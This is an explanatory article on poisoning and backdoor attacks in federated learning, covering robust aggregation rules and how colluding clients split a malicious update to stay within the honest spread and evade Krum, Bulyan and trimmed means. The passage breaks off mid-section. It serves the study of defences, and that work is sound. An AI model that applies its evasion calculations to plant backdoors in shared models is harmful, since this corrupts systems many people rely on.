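# Spreading a poisoning attack across colluding clients or training rounds in federated learning

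## Federated learning, poisoning and rules that discard outliers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and never hand over. A central server sends the current model to these parties, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result. The server combines the results into a new model and repeats the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" among the products that used it, along with proposals for medical records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

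Federated learning keeps clients' data private, but because the server sees neither the data nor the training, it cannot check that a client computed its update honestly. In a poisoning attack, a malicious client sends a harmful update instead, and the server mixes it into the shared model. Many defences compare the updates and discard or shrink those that lie far from the rest. An attacker who controls several clients, or who can wait many rounds, can respond by splitting the harmful change across them so that no single update stands out enough to be discarded or shrunk.

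### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server picks some of the available clients; for phones, these are usually devices that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program, run it on their own data, and send back the results. The server then aggregates the results and updates the model. Avent and colleagues report that phone deployments typically use 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a population between a million and ten billion, and run for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Deployments across organisations such as hospitals have perhaps 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round.

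The original method of combining the results is federated averaging. Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of clients chosen, and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the parameters that client $k$ reaches after local training. The new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} a_k \, w_{t+1}^k ,$$

where $a_k$ is client $k$'s share of all the training examples that the chosen clients hold. A client with twice the data counts twice as much.

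It is usually easier to think in changes. A client's update is $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the distance and direction in which it wants to move the model. Because the shares $a_k$ add up to one, the same formula becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} a_k \, u_k ,$$

with $\eta = 1$. The number $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which some systems set to another value. The aggregation rule is whatever function turns the updates of a round into one combined update; here it is the weighted mean.

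Honest updates never agree exactly, because each client trains on a random sequence of data batches and holds different data. One person types about football, for example, and another about tax law. McMahan and colleagues treated such non-IID data (data sets drawn from different distributions) as a defining feature of the setting. Any defence has to measure an attacker against the resulting scatter among honest updates, the honest spread.

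### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training examples, for instance by changing labels, and lets the training program run normally. In model poisoning, the attacker bypasses the program and sends any update it chooses. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, rank such attacks by the access they need. Altering the data once, before training starts, requires only write access to the client's data set. Altering it each round in response to the current model also requires reading the model. Model poisoning requires replacing the client's training code.

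Model poisoning can do anything data poisoning can, since bad data reaches the server only as a changed update. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but knew of no formal proof. Early experiments supported the conjecture. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a word predictor with about 80,000 participants and tried to make it complete certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice. Model poisoning reached 50 per cent success with 8 compromised participants, while data poisoning needed 400.

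Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or stops training from converging. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen trigger, without lowering overall accuracy. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or an ordinary feature such as the colour of a car. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the model classified green cars as birds and all other cars correctly. A server that monitors overall accuracy will eventually detect an untargeted attack but may never detect a backdoor.

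Most of the theory is about Byzantine clients, which may send anything. This worst case covers all of the above, so a rule that limits the damage from Byzantine clients also limits the damage from poisoned data, at least in principle.

### What the attacker knows

An attack's apparent strength depends heavily on what its designers assume the attacker knows. At the least, an attacker knows its own clients' data and anything the server sends them, including the current model whenever the server picks one of those clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed roughly this attacker. It controls the data, training and final weights of a few clients and can change its behaviour from round to round, but it does not control the aggregation rule or what honest clients do.

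Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume a much stronger attacker, whose Byzantine clients see every update that the honest clients propose, know the aggregation rule, and coordinate. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a theoretical and experimental study of backdoors, uses the same type of attacker. Its "full-information adaptive adversary" colludes freely and adapts its updates to the honest ones.

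An attacker can know the updates without knowing the defence, or the reverse. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows even the exact numerical threshold the server uses. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), classifies attackers' knowledge as null, partial or complete, and notes that an attacker who stays for many rounds can go from knowing little to knowing a lot.

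It is hard to imagine an attacker who can see the honest updates on other people's phones. It makes sense to assume such an attacker when testing a defence, because a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones. But an attack that succeeds with full knowledge does not show whether a realistic attacker could do the same.

### Why a lone attacker has to send a large update

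Plain averaging has no resistance at all. Blanchard and colleagues proved that any rule of the form "weighted sum with fixed weights" lets a single client dictate the result. Suppose client 1 wants the combined update to equal some vector $v$. It sends

$$u_1 = \frac{1}{a_1}\Big(v - \sum_{k \neq 1} a_k u_k\Big).$$

Put this into the sum and every honest term cancels, which leaves $v$.

The formula requires knowledge of the honest updates, but the attacker can do nearly as well without it. Once a model has almost converged, honest updates pull in different directions and roughly cancel, so the attacker can ignore them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built their attack, model replacement, on this observation. To swap the global model for a backdoored model $w^*$, the attacker sends

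$$u_1 \approx \frac{1}{\eta \, a_1}\,(w^* - w_t).$$

With thirty equal clients and $\eta = 1$, the scaling factor is 30. An attacker who leaves it out gets one thirtieth of the intended shift, and honest training in later rounds gradually removes even that. In the 2018 experiments, the factor was 100. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the image classifier's accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100 per cent, and that accuracy then declined gradually. When the same client used poisoned data but did not scale its update, it failed to plant the backdoor.

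Scaling up a malicious update so that it survives averaging also makes it stand out. Sun and colleagues measured this in 2019 with a digit recogniser trained on the handwriting of 3,383 people, thirty of them per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2, so the server could shrink every update to a length of at most 3 with little effect on honest training. An attacker who had to multiply by 30 was then limited to a shift of 0.1 before scaling, and the backdoor failed. With a limit of 5, the attack still succeeded unless the server also added a little random noise.

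All of this assumes that each round has only one attacker and that the server can inspect individual updates. Several attackers can share the scaling among themselves, and secure aggregation, a privacy technique, prevents the server from seeing individual updates.

### The standard rules

From here on, a round has $n$ clients with equal weight, and at most $f$ of them are malicious. Each rule takes the updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and returns a combined update $g$. The $c$-th coordinate of client $i$'s update, $u_{i,c}$, is the change the client proposes to the $c$-th parameter.

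Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a bound $M$ to length $M$, keeps its direction, and then averages:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i}{\max(1, \|u_i\|/M)} .$$

The server could instead reject any update longer than $M$. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows $M$, because the attacker will keep each update just under that limit.

Two of the rules treat every parameter as a separate vote. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter:

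$$g_c = \mathrm{median}\{u_{1,c}, \dots, u_{n,c}\}.$$

The trimmed mean drops the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values for each parameter and averages the set $U_c$ of those that remain:

$$g_c = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_c} x .$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$g = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z - u_i\| .$$

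Distances enter unsquared, and this is the source of its robustness: minimising the sum of squared distances would give back the ordinary mean. Pillutla and colleagues use it with a classical guarantee. If malicious clients hold a fraction $\theta < 1/2$ of the weight, the geometric median lies no farther from any reference point than

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. For one malicious client in seven the factor is 2.4. The malicious updates themselves do not appear in the bound, so making them longer gains nothing past a certain point.

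Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the submitted updates unchanged, the one with the closest neighbours. For each update it adds up the squared distances to the set $N_i$ of its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and it picks the update with the lowest score:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2 , \qquad g = u_{i^*} \ \text{ with } \ i^* = \arg\min_i s_i .$$

The score must count only near neighbours, because two malicious clients could beat a score that counted all the other updates. One would send a huge update that drags the overall average far away, and the other would send that average, which would then have the lowest score. Krum needs $n > 2f+2$. Its convergence guarantee also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and that their errors are small compared with the true gradient (the direction in which an ideal honest update would point).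 For $n=7$ and $f=1$, Blanchard and colleagues' theorem requires the gradient to be about 4.2 times as long as the typical honest error. Real federated training may well violate both assumptions.

Krum has a further weakness in models with many parameters, because it scores each update by its overall distance from other updates. Suppose honest updates scatter around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Two honest updates are then typically separated by a squared distance of $2d\sigma^2$. A malicious update that equals the honest average except in one coordinate, where it is off by $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, has a typical squared distance to an honest update of $d\sigma^2 + d\sigma^2$, which is also $2d\sigma^2$. With a million parameters, the error in that coordinate is a thousand standard deviations.

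Bulyan is the repair. In the form that *FedGraM* (2025) gives, it runs Krum or a similar rule repeatedly until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. Then it goes through the parameters one at a time, finds the median of the selected values, and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to that median:

$$g_c = \frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{i \in M_c} u_{i,c} ,$$

where $M_c$ contains the clients with those closest values. A wild entry in a single coordinate now has to survive a vote on that coordinate. The price is visible in the denominator: $n$ has to exceed $4f$, so the rule can cope with fewer than a quarter of the clients being malicious.

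The server also has to set a parameter in advance for all of these rules except the two medians. Trimming, Krum and Bulyan need a guess at the number of malicious clients, and clipping needs a bound.

### Seven numbers

A model with a single parameter illustrates how the rules work. Six honest clients send the updates 5, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, whose mean is 10. A seventh client sends −200 to push the parameter the other way.

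| Rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (60 − 200) / 7 | −20 |
| Norm clipping, M = 15 | −200 becomes −15 | 6.4 |
| Median | middle of the seven values | 10 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | −200 and 13 drop out | 9.4 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 11 has the lowest score (10); −200 scores 174,327 | 11 |

The plain mean has the wrong sign, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Every other rule gives the right sign, and all except clipping are within 1 of the honest mean. For single numbers, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. If the attacker submits −2,000 instead, the plain mean falls to −277 and no other entry in the table changes.

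The trimmed mean gives 9.4 rather than 10 because it discards an honest 13 along with the −200. If the attacker had sent 5, the same value as the lowest honest client, the rule would have dropped one of the two 5s and the 13, and the result would again be 9.4. The 5 would therefore do as much damage as the −200, and no outlier test could distinguish it from an honest update.

These rules limit how far malicious clients can shift the result but don't remove their influence, and for every rule except clipping, the limit depends on how widely the honest updates scatter. *Cronus* (2019) states Krum's premise that honest updates lie close to each other, so the update with the nearest neighbours should be a safe choice. This protects the model only if an attacker has to deviate by more than roughly the honest spread to do much harm. Model replacement by a lone client fits that assumption well.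 So does the intuition in *Hammer and Anvil* that outlier detection catches backdoored updates more easily the further they deviate, although its analysis also finds that large deviations can help the attacker, because defences that try to remove a backdoor afterwards then struggle to do so without damaging the model. Yin and colleagues warned in 2018 that the assumption can fail, because malicious machines that send only moderate values are hard to detect and even a few of them can significantly reduce performance.

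## Dividing one malicious shift among several clients

A lone attacker has to scale up its update for it to survive averaging, and the size of the scaled update exposes it. The scaling factor was 30 or 100 in the experiments of 2018 and 2019. An attacker who controls several clients can divide the scaled update among them. In those experiments, when the server happened to pick more than one of the attacker's clients in a round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues split the update so that the pieces added up to a single backdoored model, and Sun and colleagues assumed an even split. Splitting makes each malicious update smaller and distorts the averages and distances that the server uses to decide which updates are outliers.

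### How far each colluder has to deviate

Suppose a round has $n$ updates of equal weight. The $n-m$ honest ones average $\mu$, and each of the $m$ colluders sends $\mu + D$. The average of the whole round is then

$$\frac{(n-m)\,\mu + m\,(\mu + D)}{n} = \mu + \frac{m}{n}\,D ,$$

so a shift of $\Delta$ requires

$$D = \frac{n\Delta}{m} .$$

The colluders don't all have to send the same vector. If their deviations differ, it is enough that the deviations average $n\Delta/m$.

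A lone attacker among 100 clients has to deviate by 30 standard deviations of the honest values to shift the average of one parameter by 0.3. Ten colluders need to deviate by 3 each, and twenty by 1.5. If honest values follow a bell curve, only about one in 370 deviates by 3 or more, but 13 per cent deviate by 1.5 or more. A server that discards every update at least as far out as those of twenty colluders would therefore also discard about eleven of the eighty honest updates. The 2019 attack known as "A Little Is Enough" exploits this overlap between malicious and honest updates.

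The first few colluders reduce each client's deviation the most. Adding nine clients to a lone attacker lowers it from 30 to 3, and adding ten more lowers it only to 1.5. The deviations still sum to 30 in each case, but the sum of their squares falls from 900 to 90 and then to 45, which helps the attacker against rules such as Krum that use squared distances.

### Clipping caps the joint push

Now let the server shorten every update to a length of at most $\tau$ before it averages. The colluders' updates then add up to a vector of length at most $m\tau$, which they reach by all pointing the same way. Their joint push on the average in one round is at most

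$$\frac{m\tau}{n} .$$

The server can lower this cap by lowering $\tau$, but setting the cap to zero would also reduce every honest client's update to zero. The cap rises in proportion to the number of colluders.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a lone attacker failed under a bound of 3 but succeeded under a bound of 5, which let it shift the model by 0.17. Two colluders in the same round could shift it by 0.2 even under the bound of 3. It is fairly safe to infer that they would have succeeded, although Sun and colleagues compared these bounds with only one attacker per round.

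Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping against a group of colluding clients. They trained a word predictor with 1,000 participants per round, and the server clipped each update and added random noise to the average. The server sends the clipping bound to every participant, so the attacker knew it and scaled its updates to fit just inside. The backdoor remained effective when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants. With the bound of 15 used in part of the experiment, 50 colluders can together move the average by up to 0.75. The attack failed for five of the ten trigger sentences because the backdoored model needed a larger update than the bound allowed. Tighter bounds and stronger noise defeated the backdoor but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

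*MPAF* (2022) presents an untargeted attack by fake clients, which lowered the accuracy of a classifier of clothing images even though the server combined clipping with the trimmed mean. According to *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), the threat that remains once a server bounds the length of updates was a matter of debate.

### Colluders distort the measurements

A server has to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates from all the updates it receives, including the malicious ones. A group of outliers can therefore change the estimates so much that its members no longer look like outliers, an effect statisticians call masking.

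The effect is easy to calculate for a server that uses the ordinary mean and standard deviation. If $m$ identical colluders deviate by $D$, the computed mean moves towards them by $mD/n$, so they appear to be only $(1-m/n)D$ away from it. They also inflate the computed variance. In units where the honest standard deviation is 1, the variance becomes

$$s^2 = \Big(1-\frac{m}{n}\Big) + \frac{m}{n}\Big(1-\frac{m}{n}\Big)D^2 .$$

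For the attack on 100 clients, this gives:

| Colluders | True deviation | Distance from computed mean | Computed standard deviation | Apparent deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 29.7 | 3.15 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.31 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.1 |

The apparent deviation, the distance divided by $s$, stays below $\sqrt{(n-m)/m}$ however large $D$ becomes. This limit is 3 for ten colluders among a hundred clients and 2 for twenty. A filter that discards updates more than three computed standard deviations from the mean will therefore never remove ten identical colluders among a hundred clients.

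The median doesn't have this runaway problem, but colluders can still shift it. If twenty of 100 clients collude and all send high values for a parameter, the median rises to a point that 50 of the 80 honest values lie below. If the honest values follow a bell curve, that point is 0.32 honest standard deviations above the honest median. A lone attacker moves the median by about 0.01 standard deviations, and ten colluders move it by 0.14. The median is therefore far better than the plain mean against a lone attacker who deviates by 30 standard deviations, but slightly worse against twenty who each deviate by 1.5. Any value above 0.32 from the twenty would move the median just as much.

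Colluders help each other get past Krum by serving as near neighbours. If the server allows for 12 malicious clients out of 51, Krum scores each update by its distances to its $51-12-2 = 37$ nearest neighbours. If the 12 colluders send identical updates, each has 11 neighbours at distance zero, and only the other 26 add to its score.

How much this buys can be estimated for a model with many parameters. Let honest updates scatter around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. An honest update then has a typical score of $37 \times 2d\sigma^2 = 74\,d\sigma^2$. A colluder at an overall distance $D$ from the honest mean has a typical squared distance of $d\sigma^2 + D^2$ to an honest update, so its score is $26\,(d\sigma^2 + D^2)$. It beats the honest updates as long as

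$$D^2 < \frac{48}{26}\,d\sigma^2 \approx 1.85\,d\sigma^2 .$$

An attacker without copies would have 37 such terms in its score and could only go up to $D^2 = d\sigma^2$, the typical squared distance of an honest update from the mean. With copies, the colluders can go 36 per cent farther from the mean than a typical honest update and still win.

Krum then returns the winning update whole, without the factor $m/n$ that dilutes a colluder's update in an average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this made their backdoor easier to plant. The attacker trained a backdoored model close to the current global model and submitted it, without scaling, for every participant it controlled. In an experiment with 1,000 participants in one round, honest updates were so scattered that Krum picked the attacker's model with high probability even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the participants.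 The estimate above suggests this happens because an update near the middle has a typical squared distance of $d\sigma^2$ to the honest updates, half the typical squared distance between two honest updates.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof limits what masking can achieve. A malicious update can be selected only if its score is no higher than that of any honest update, so the distances among honest updates bound how far it can be from them. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. It requires the true gradient to be at least 4.2 times the typical honest error when one client in seven is malicious, and 23.5 times when 12 in 51 are.

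### What the attack depends on

Dividing the shift helps the attacker under four conditions, each of which can fail: the server evaluates each update separately, the updates it accepts carry similar weight, honest clients' updates differ from each other, and enough colluders take part in the same round.

Updates that look ordinary individually can look odd as a group, because honest clients rarely agree very closely. *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes colluders who form tight clusters outside the honest range from those who stay inside it but send almost identical updates. Its defence links updates by similarity across several rounds and looks for suspicious communities. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) changes the neighbour score to ignore each update's $f-1$ nearest neighbours and penalise updates whose surroundings are too uniform. With $f = 12$, it ignores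 the 11 copies that helped the colluders in Krum. This removes the benefit of sending copies, but colluders can divide a shift without them, because only the average of their deviations is fixed.

Secure aggregation also removes the need to divide the shift, because the server can't judge any single update and a lone attacker can send the full deviation of 30. Sun and colleagues pointed to cryptographic range proofs as a way for the server to enforce a length bound without seeing the updates, but doing so efficiently was still an open research problem in 2019. Where such proofs work, the cap $m\tau/n$ applies, so dividing the shift matters again.

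If the colluders together hold a fraction $A$ of the total weight, each must deviate by $\Delta/A$. Under federated averaging, an attacker can gain a large share of the weight if the server trusts the data sizes that clients report. Ten colluders who each claim five times as much data as an honest client hold 50/140 of the weight, so each needs a deviation of 0.84 instead of 3. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* therefore calls weighting by data size unsafe without further precautions. If the ten start with the same weight as honest clients and a defence recognises them and halves it, the necessary deviation rises from 3 to 5.7. Krum gives all the weight to one update, so colluders cannot divide the shift, and the other colluders can only help that update get selected.

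Whether a deviation looks large depends on how much honest updates differ from one another. As long as colluders are a minority, $n/m$ is greater than 2, so each must deviate by more than twice the shift it wants, however finely the group divides the work. If all honest updates were identical, even the smallest such deviation would stand out. A server can reduce the honest spread somewhat by asking clients to train on larger batches. Blanchard and colleagues note that averaging over a batch divides the noise by the square root of the batch size. Batches sixteen times as large would cut the noise to a quarter, so the twenty colluders' deviation, measured against the honest spread, would rise from 1.5 to 6. Larger batches reduce only sampling noise, not client drift, which is the lasting difference that comes from each client's own data.

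$m$ counts only the colluders in a single round, and the attacker usually can't control which clients the server picks. If only two of the twenty colluders take part and each keeps to a deviation of 1.5, they shift the average by 0.03 instead of 0.3. Each would have to deviate by 15 to produce the full shift. An attacker who controls many clients overall may therefore still have too few in most rounds to hide the shift this way.

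### A limit that no rule can beat

Better rules can reduce the colluders' influence, but only up to a point. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define what a good rule should achieve. Write $\delta = m/n$ for the colluding fraction (it has nothing to do with the shift $\Delta$), $\bar{x}$ for the average of the honest updates and $\hat{x}$ for the rule's output. Honest updates are independent, and the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most $\rho^2$. If they all come from one distribution, that distance is twice their variance. A rule is a robust aggregator if there is a constant $c$ such that

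$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}\|^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2$$

for every $\delta$ up to some breakdown point $\delta_{\max}$, which is at most one half. The left side is a squared error, so the error itself may grow like $\sqrt{\delta}\,\rho$.

The limit that clipping places on colluders explains why the squared error is of order $\delta\rho^2$. Suppose the server has a good guess at the centre and clips each update's distance from that guess to $\tau$. The colluders can then push the average by at most $\delta\tau$. If every honest update lay within $\rho$ of the guess, the server could set $\tau = \rho$ without clipping any of them, and the squared error would be only $\delta^2\rho^2$. But $\rho^2$ limits only the average squared distance, so a few honest updates may lie much farther out, and tight clipping would cut off what they contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore make $\tau$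 proportional to $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$, which lets the colluders push the average by order $\sqrt{\delta}\,\rho$ and add a squared error of order $\delta\rho^2$.

Their rule, centred clipping, meets the definition for $\delta$ up to 0.1 with $c = 4000$. This bound is useless in practice because, with a tenth of the clients colluding, it allows an error of 28 times the honest clients' standard deviation. They did not try to optimise the constant, and the theorem shows how the error grows with $\delta$ and $\rho$ but not how large it actually is.

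No rule can beat that order for every kind of honest data. The proof describes two situations that the server can't tell apart. For example, the server might receive 100 single-parameter updates, ninety of them 0 and ten of them 3.16, when up to twenty clients could be malicious. If everyone is honest and one client in ten has unusual data, the right answer is about 0.32. If the ninety are honest and the other ten are colluders imitating clients with unusual data, the right answer is 0. Because the server receives the same numbers in both cases, its result will be off by at least about 0.16 in one of them.

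In general, the rare value is $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$ and an honest client sends it with probability $\delta/2$. The two right answers then differ by

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\delta}} \cdot \frac{\delta}{2} = \frac{\sqrt{\delta}\,\rho}{2} ,$$

and the square of this is $\delta\rho^2/4$. The theorem states the lower bound as $\delta\rho^2$, without the quarter. The proof supports the order but not that constant. Recruiting more clients doesn't help if the same fraction of them collude, because $n$ does not appear in the expression. The limit also applies to each round separately, which leaves room for errors that accumulate over time.

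Dividing an attack among more clients also widens the gap between the two right answers. In a round of 100 clients with an honest standard deviation of 1, the gap is 0.07 for one malicious client, 0.22 for ten and 0.32 for twenty. A shift of 0.3 is therefore far outside the gap for a lone attacker but just inside it for twenty colluders. These figures are a worst case because they assume that honest clients occasionally send extreme values that matter. If honest updates never include such values, a server can clip harder and do better than these gaps imply.

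The bound is zero if either $\delta$ or $\rho$ is zero. With no colluders ($\delta = 0$), the server can take the plain average, which is exact. With no honest spread ($\rho = 0$), all honest clients send the same vector, and the server can return the vector that more than half of the clients sent. Medians and Krum are exact when $\rho = 0$ but not when $\delta = 0$. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of honest clients who each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, so they are wrong even without an attacker.

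At $\delta = 1/2$, the server's error can be arbitrarily large even if all honest clients send the same value. Half of the clients could send $a$ and the other half $b$. The server may know that the honest clients agree, but it cannot tell which half is honest, and $a$ and $b$ can be any distance apart.

The trouble starts well before the halfway mark. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare a rule's squared error with the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean, for any set of inputs. They call the worst-case ratio $\kappa$ and show that with $f$ malicious clients no rule can have

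$$\kappa < \frac{f}{n-2f} .$$

For 100 clients, this minimum is 1/8 with ten malicious clients, 1/3 with twenty, 2 with forty and 24.5 with forty-nine. Its square root, the unavoidable worst-case error, rises from 0.35 honest standard deviations to about 5. When $f$ is small, the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of the minimum, but the guarantees for Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median stay at a $\kappa$ of around 1 even with very few malicious clients. Allouah and colleagues fix this by replacing each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included, before applying the rule. This lowers $\kappa$ to the order of $f/n$ when malicious clients are few, but the same minimum still applies, and it grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$.

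## Keeping each malicious update within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes a simple attack that worked against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. The colluders all send the same values, with every parameter changed by a small amount. The designers of these rules had assumed that an attacker must change at least one parameter by a large amount.

They studied distributed training in which every client holds a random share of the same data set. Honest updates then differ only through sampling noise, so an attacker has less room to deviate than in federated learning with non-IID data. Their attacker sees only the data on the machines it controls.

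### Choosing the deviation

For each parameter $j$, the colluders work out what their own clients would honestly have sent and take the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of those values. Since everyone's data come from the same distribution, these estimates also describe the other clients. They are rough (the mean of twelve values is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations), but the attack tolerates that. Every colluder then sends

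$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

The number $z$ should be as large as possible without the server discarding the value. Rules built around the median keep values near the middle, so Baruch and colleagues looked for the largest $z$ at which the colluders' common value would itself be the median. A majority of $n$ clients is $\lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor$. With $m$ colluders, the attacker therefore needs

$$s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$$

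honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out on the same side. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The preprint takes the largest $z$ with

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} .$$

In its example, 24 of 50 clients are corrupt. A majority is 26, so $s = 2$, the fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, and $z$ is 1.75.

That value is too high. Four per cent of 50 clients is two, but 24 of the 50 are the colluders themselves. Among the 26 honest clients, only about one on average lies beyond 1.75, and there are two or more only 28 per cent of the time. To expect two, the attacker has to count honest clients only:

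$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-m-s}{n-m} = \frac{24}{26} = 0.923 ,$$

which gives $z = 1.43$. In NeurIPS's reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), a referee wrote out the condition with this second fraction, so the conference submission seems to have had the correct version already.

In this example, overshooting weakens the attack only slightly. If the 24 colluders all submit values above every honest one, the median is still the average of the two highest honest values.

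The experiments used larger values of $z$ than either version of the formula gives. They had 51 clients and up to 12 colluders, the most that Bulyan is designed to handle. With 12 colluders, $s$ is 14, and the preprint's formula gives $z = 0.60$ while the corrected one gives 0.36. Baruch and colleagues used 1.5 with 12 colluders on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1.0 with 20 per cent corrupt clients on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They had taken the 1.75 from the example with twice as many colluders and lowered it to allow for estimation errors. At 1.5, only two or three of the 39 honest values lie further out than the colluders' value, which would need 14 further out to be the median.

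The attack worked even though the colluders did not control the median. They only need to submit values close to it, because the aggregation rule then includes those values in its average and discards honest values that are further away.

### Why plain averaging did best

The CIFAR-10 network had about a million parameters and reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. Baruch and colleagues reported that with $z = 1$ and a fifth of the clients corrupt, accuracy dropped by 66 per cent under Krum, 52 per cent under Bulyan, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean and 28 per cent under plain averaging.

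These must be relative drops, since a fall of 66 percentage points from 59.6 would end below zero. That puts Krum's accuracy at about 20 per cent. In another experiment, they shifted every client's update by one standard deviation under plain averaging, and accuracy was 20.9 per cent. This supports the relative reading because Krum uses a single update unchanged, so if it picks a colluder's, the model also moves by the full standard deviation.

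The order of the four rules depends on how much of the colluders' shift each one lets through. The estimates below assume that ten of the 51 clients collude and that the honest clients' values follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Estimated shift, in honest standard deviations | Reported relative fall | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
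| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% | 20% |

The plain average includes all 41 honest clients, which reduces the colluders' shift to 10/51 of its size. Baruch and colleagues tested the trimmed mean used inside Bulyan, which keeps the $n-2m = 31$ values nearest to the median. The colluders have already pulled the median up to about 0.3, so all ten of their values are among those 31. The rule discards about twenty honest values, including fourteen low ones that would have pulled the result back. The ordinary trimmed mean, which drops ten values from each end, would let through about 0.3 on the same assumptions.

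Bulyan filters updates in two stages, and both can increase the colluders' share. It first uses Krum to select 31 updates. If all ten colluders are among them, their share rises from a fifth to a third. The second stage averages only the 11 values nearest the new median, and more than half of those come from colluders.

Some of the reported loss of accuracy may come from the aggregation rules rather than the attack. All results are compared with plain averaging, but Krum trains on only one client's update per round and would probably lose some accuracy without any attack. Still, Krum's accuracy fell by a third when only 5 per cent of the clients were corrupt.

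A server can't go back to averaging, because a single attacker with a scaled-up update would then control the model. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's aggregation rule could have one colluder send a scaled-up update and keep the rest within the honest spread.

For backdoors, the colluders trained a model with the planted behaviour and kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the estimated honest mean. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81 per cent of triggered images under the trimmed mean, 84 per cent under Bulyan and 95 per cent under Krum, but on only 7 per cent under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 points under the three robust rules. In an MNIST run with $z = 1$, however, the backdoor worked every time under averaging too.

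The NeurIPS referees raised doubts that still apply. One pointed out that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 colluders used only their own data. Another noted that DRACO, a 2018 defence, makes no assumption about the size of an attack. DRACO has several machines compute the same gradient so that the server can compare the results, which federated learning cannot do because each client's data stay with the client. A third referee asked whether the main message, that defences fail outside their assumptions, was "somehow a tautology".

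Krum's guarantee assumes that honest updates agree closely. Here it requires the true gradient to be 23.5 times as long as the typical honest error. If that were so, adding a deviation as long as one honest error would turn the update by at most 2.4 degrees, and the attack would be harmless. *A Little Is Enough* lists high variance between clients as a condition for the attack in its abstract. Shifting all clients by half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1 to 89.0 per cent on MNIST, and from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, where clients disagree more.

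### Many small shifts that point the same way

About a third of honest values lie at least one standard deviation from the mean. A shift of that size still does a lot of damage because the model has so many parameters.

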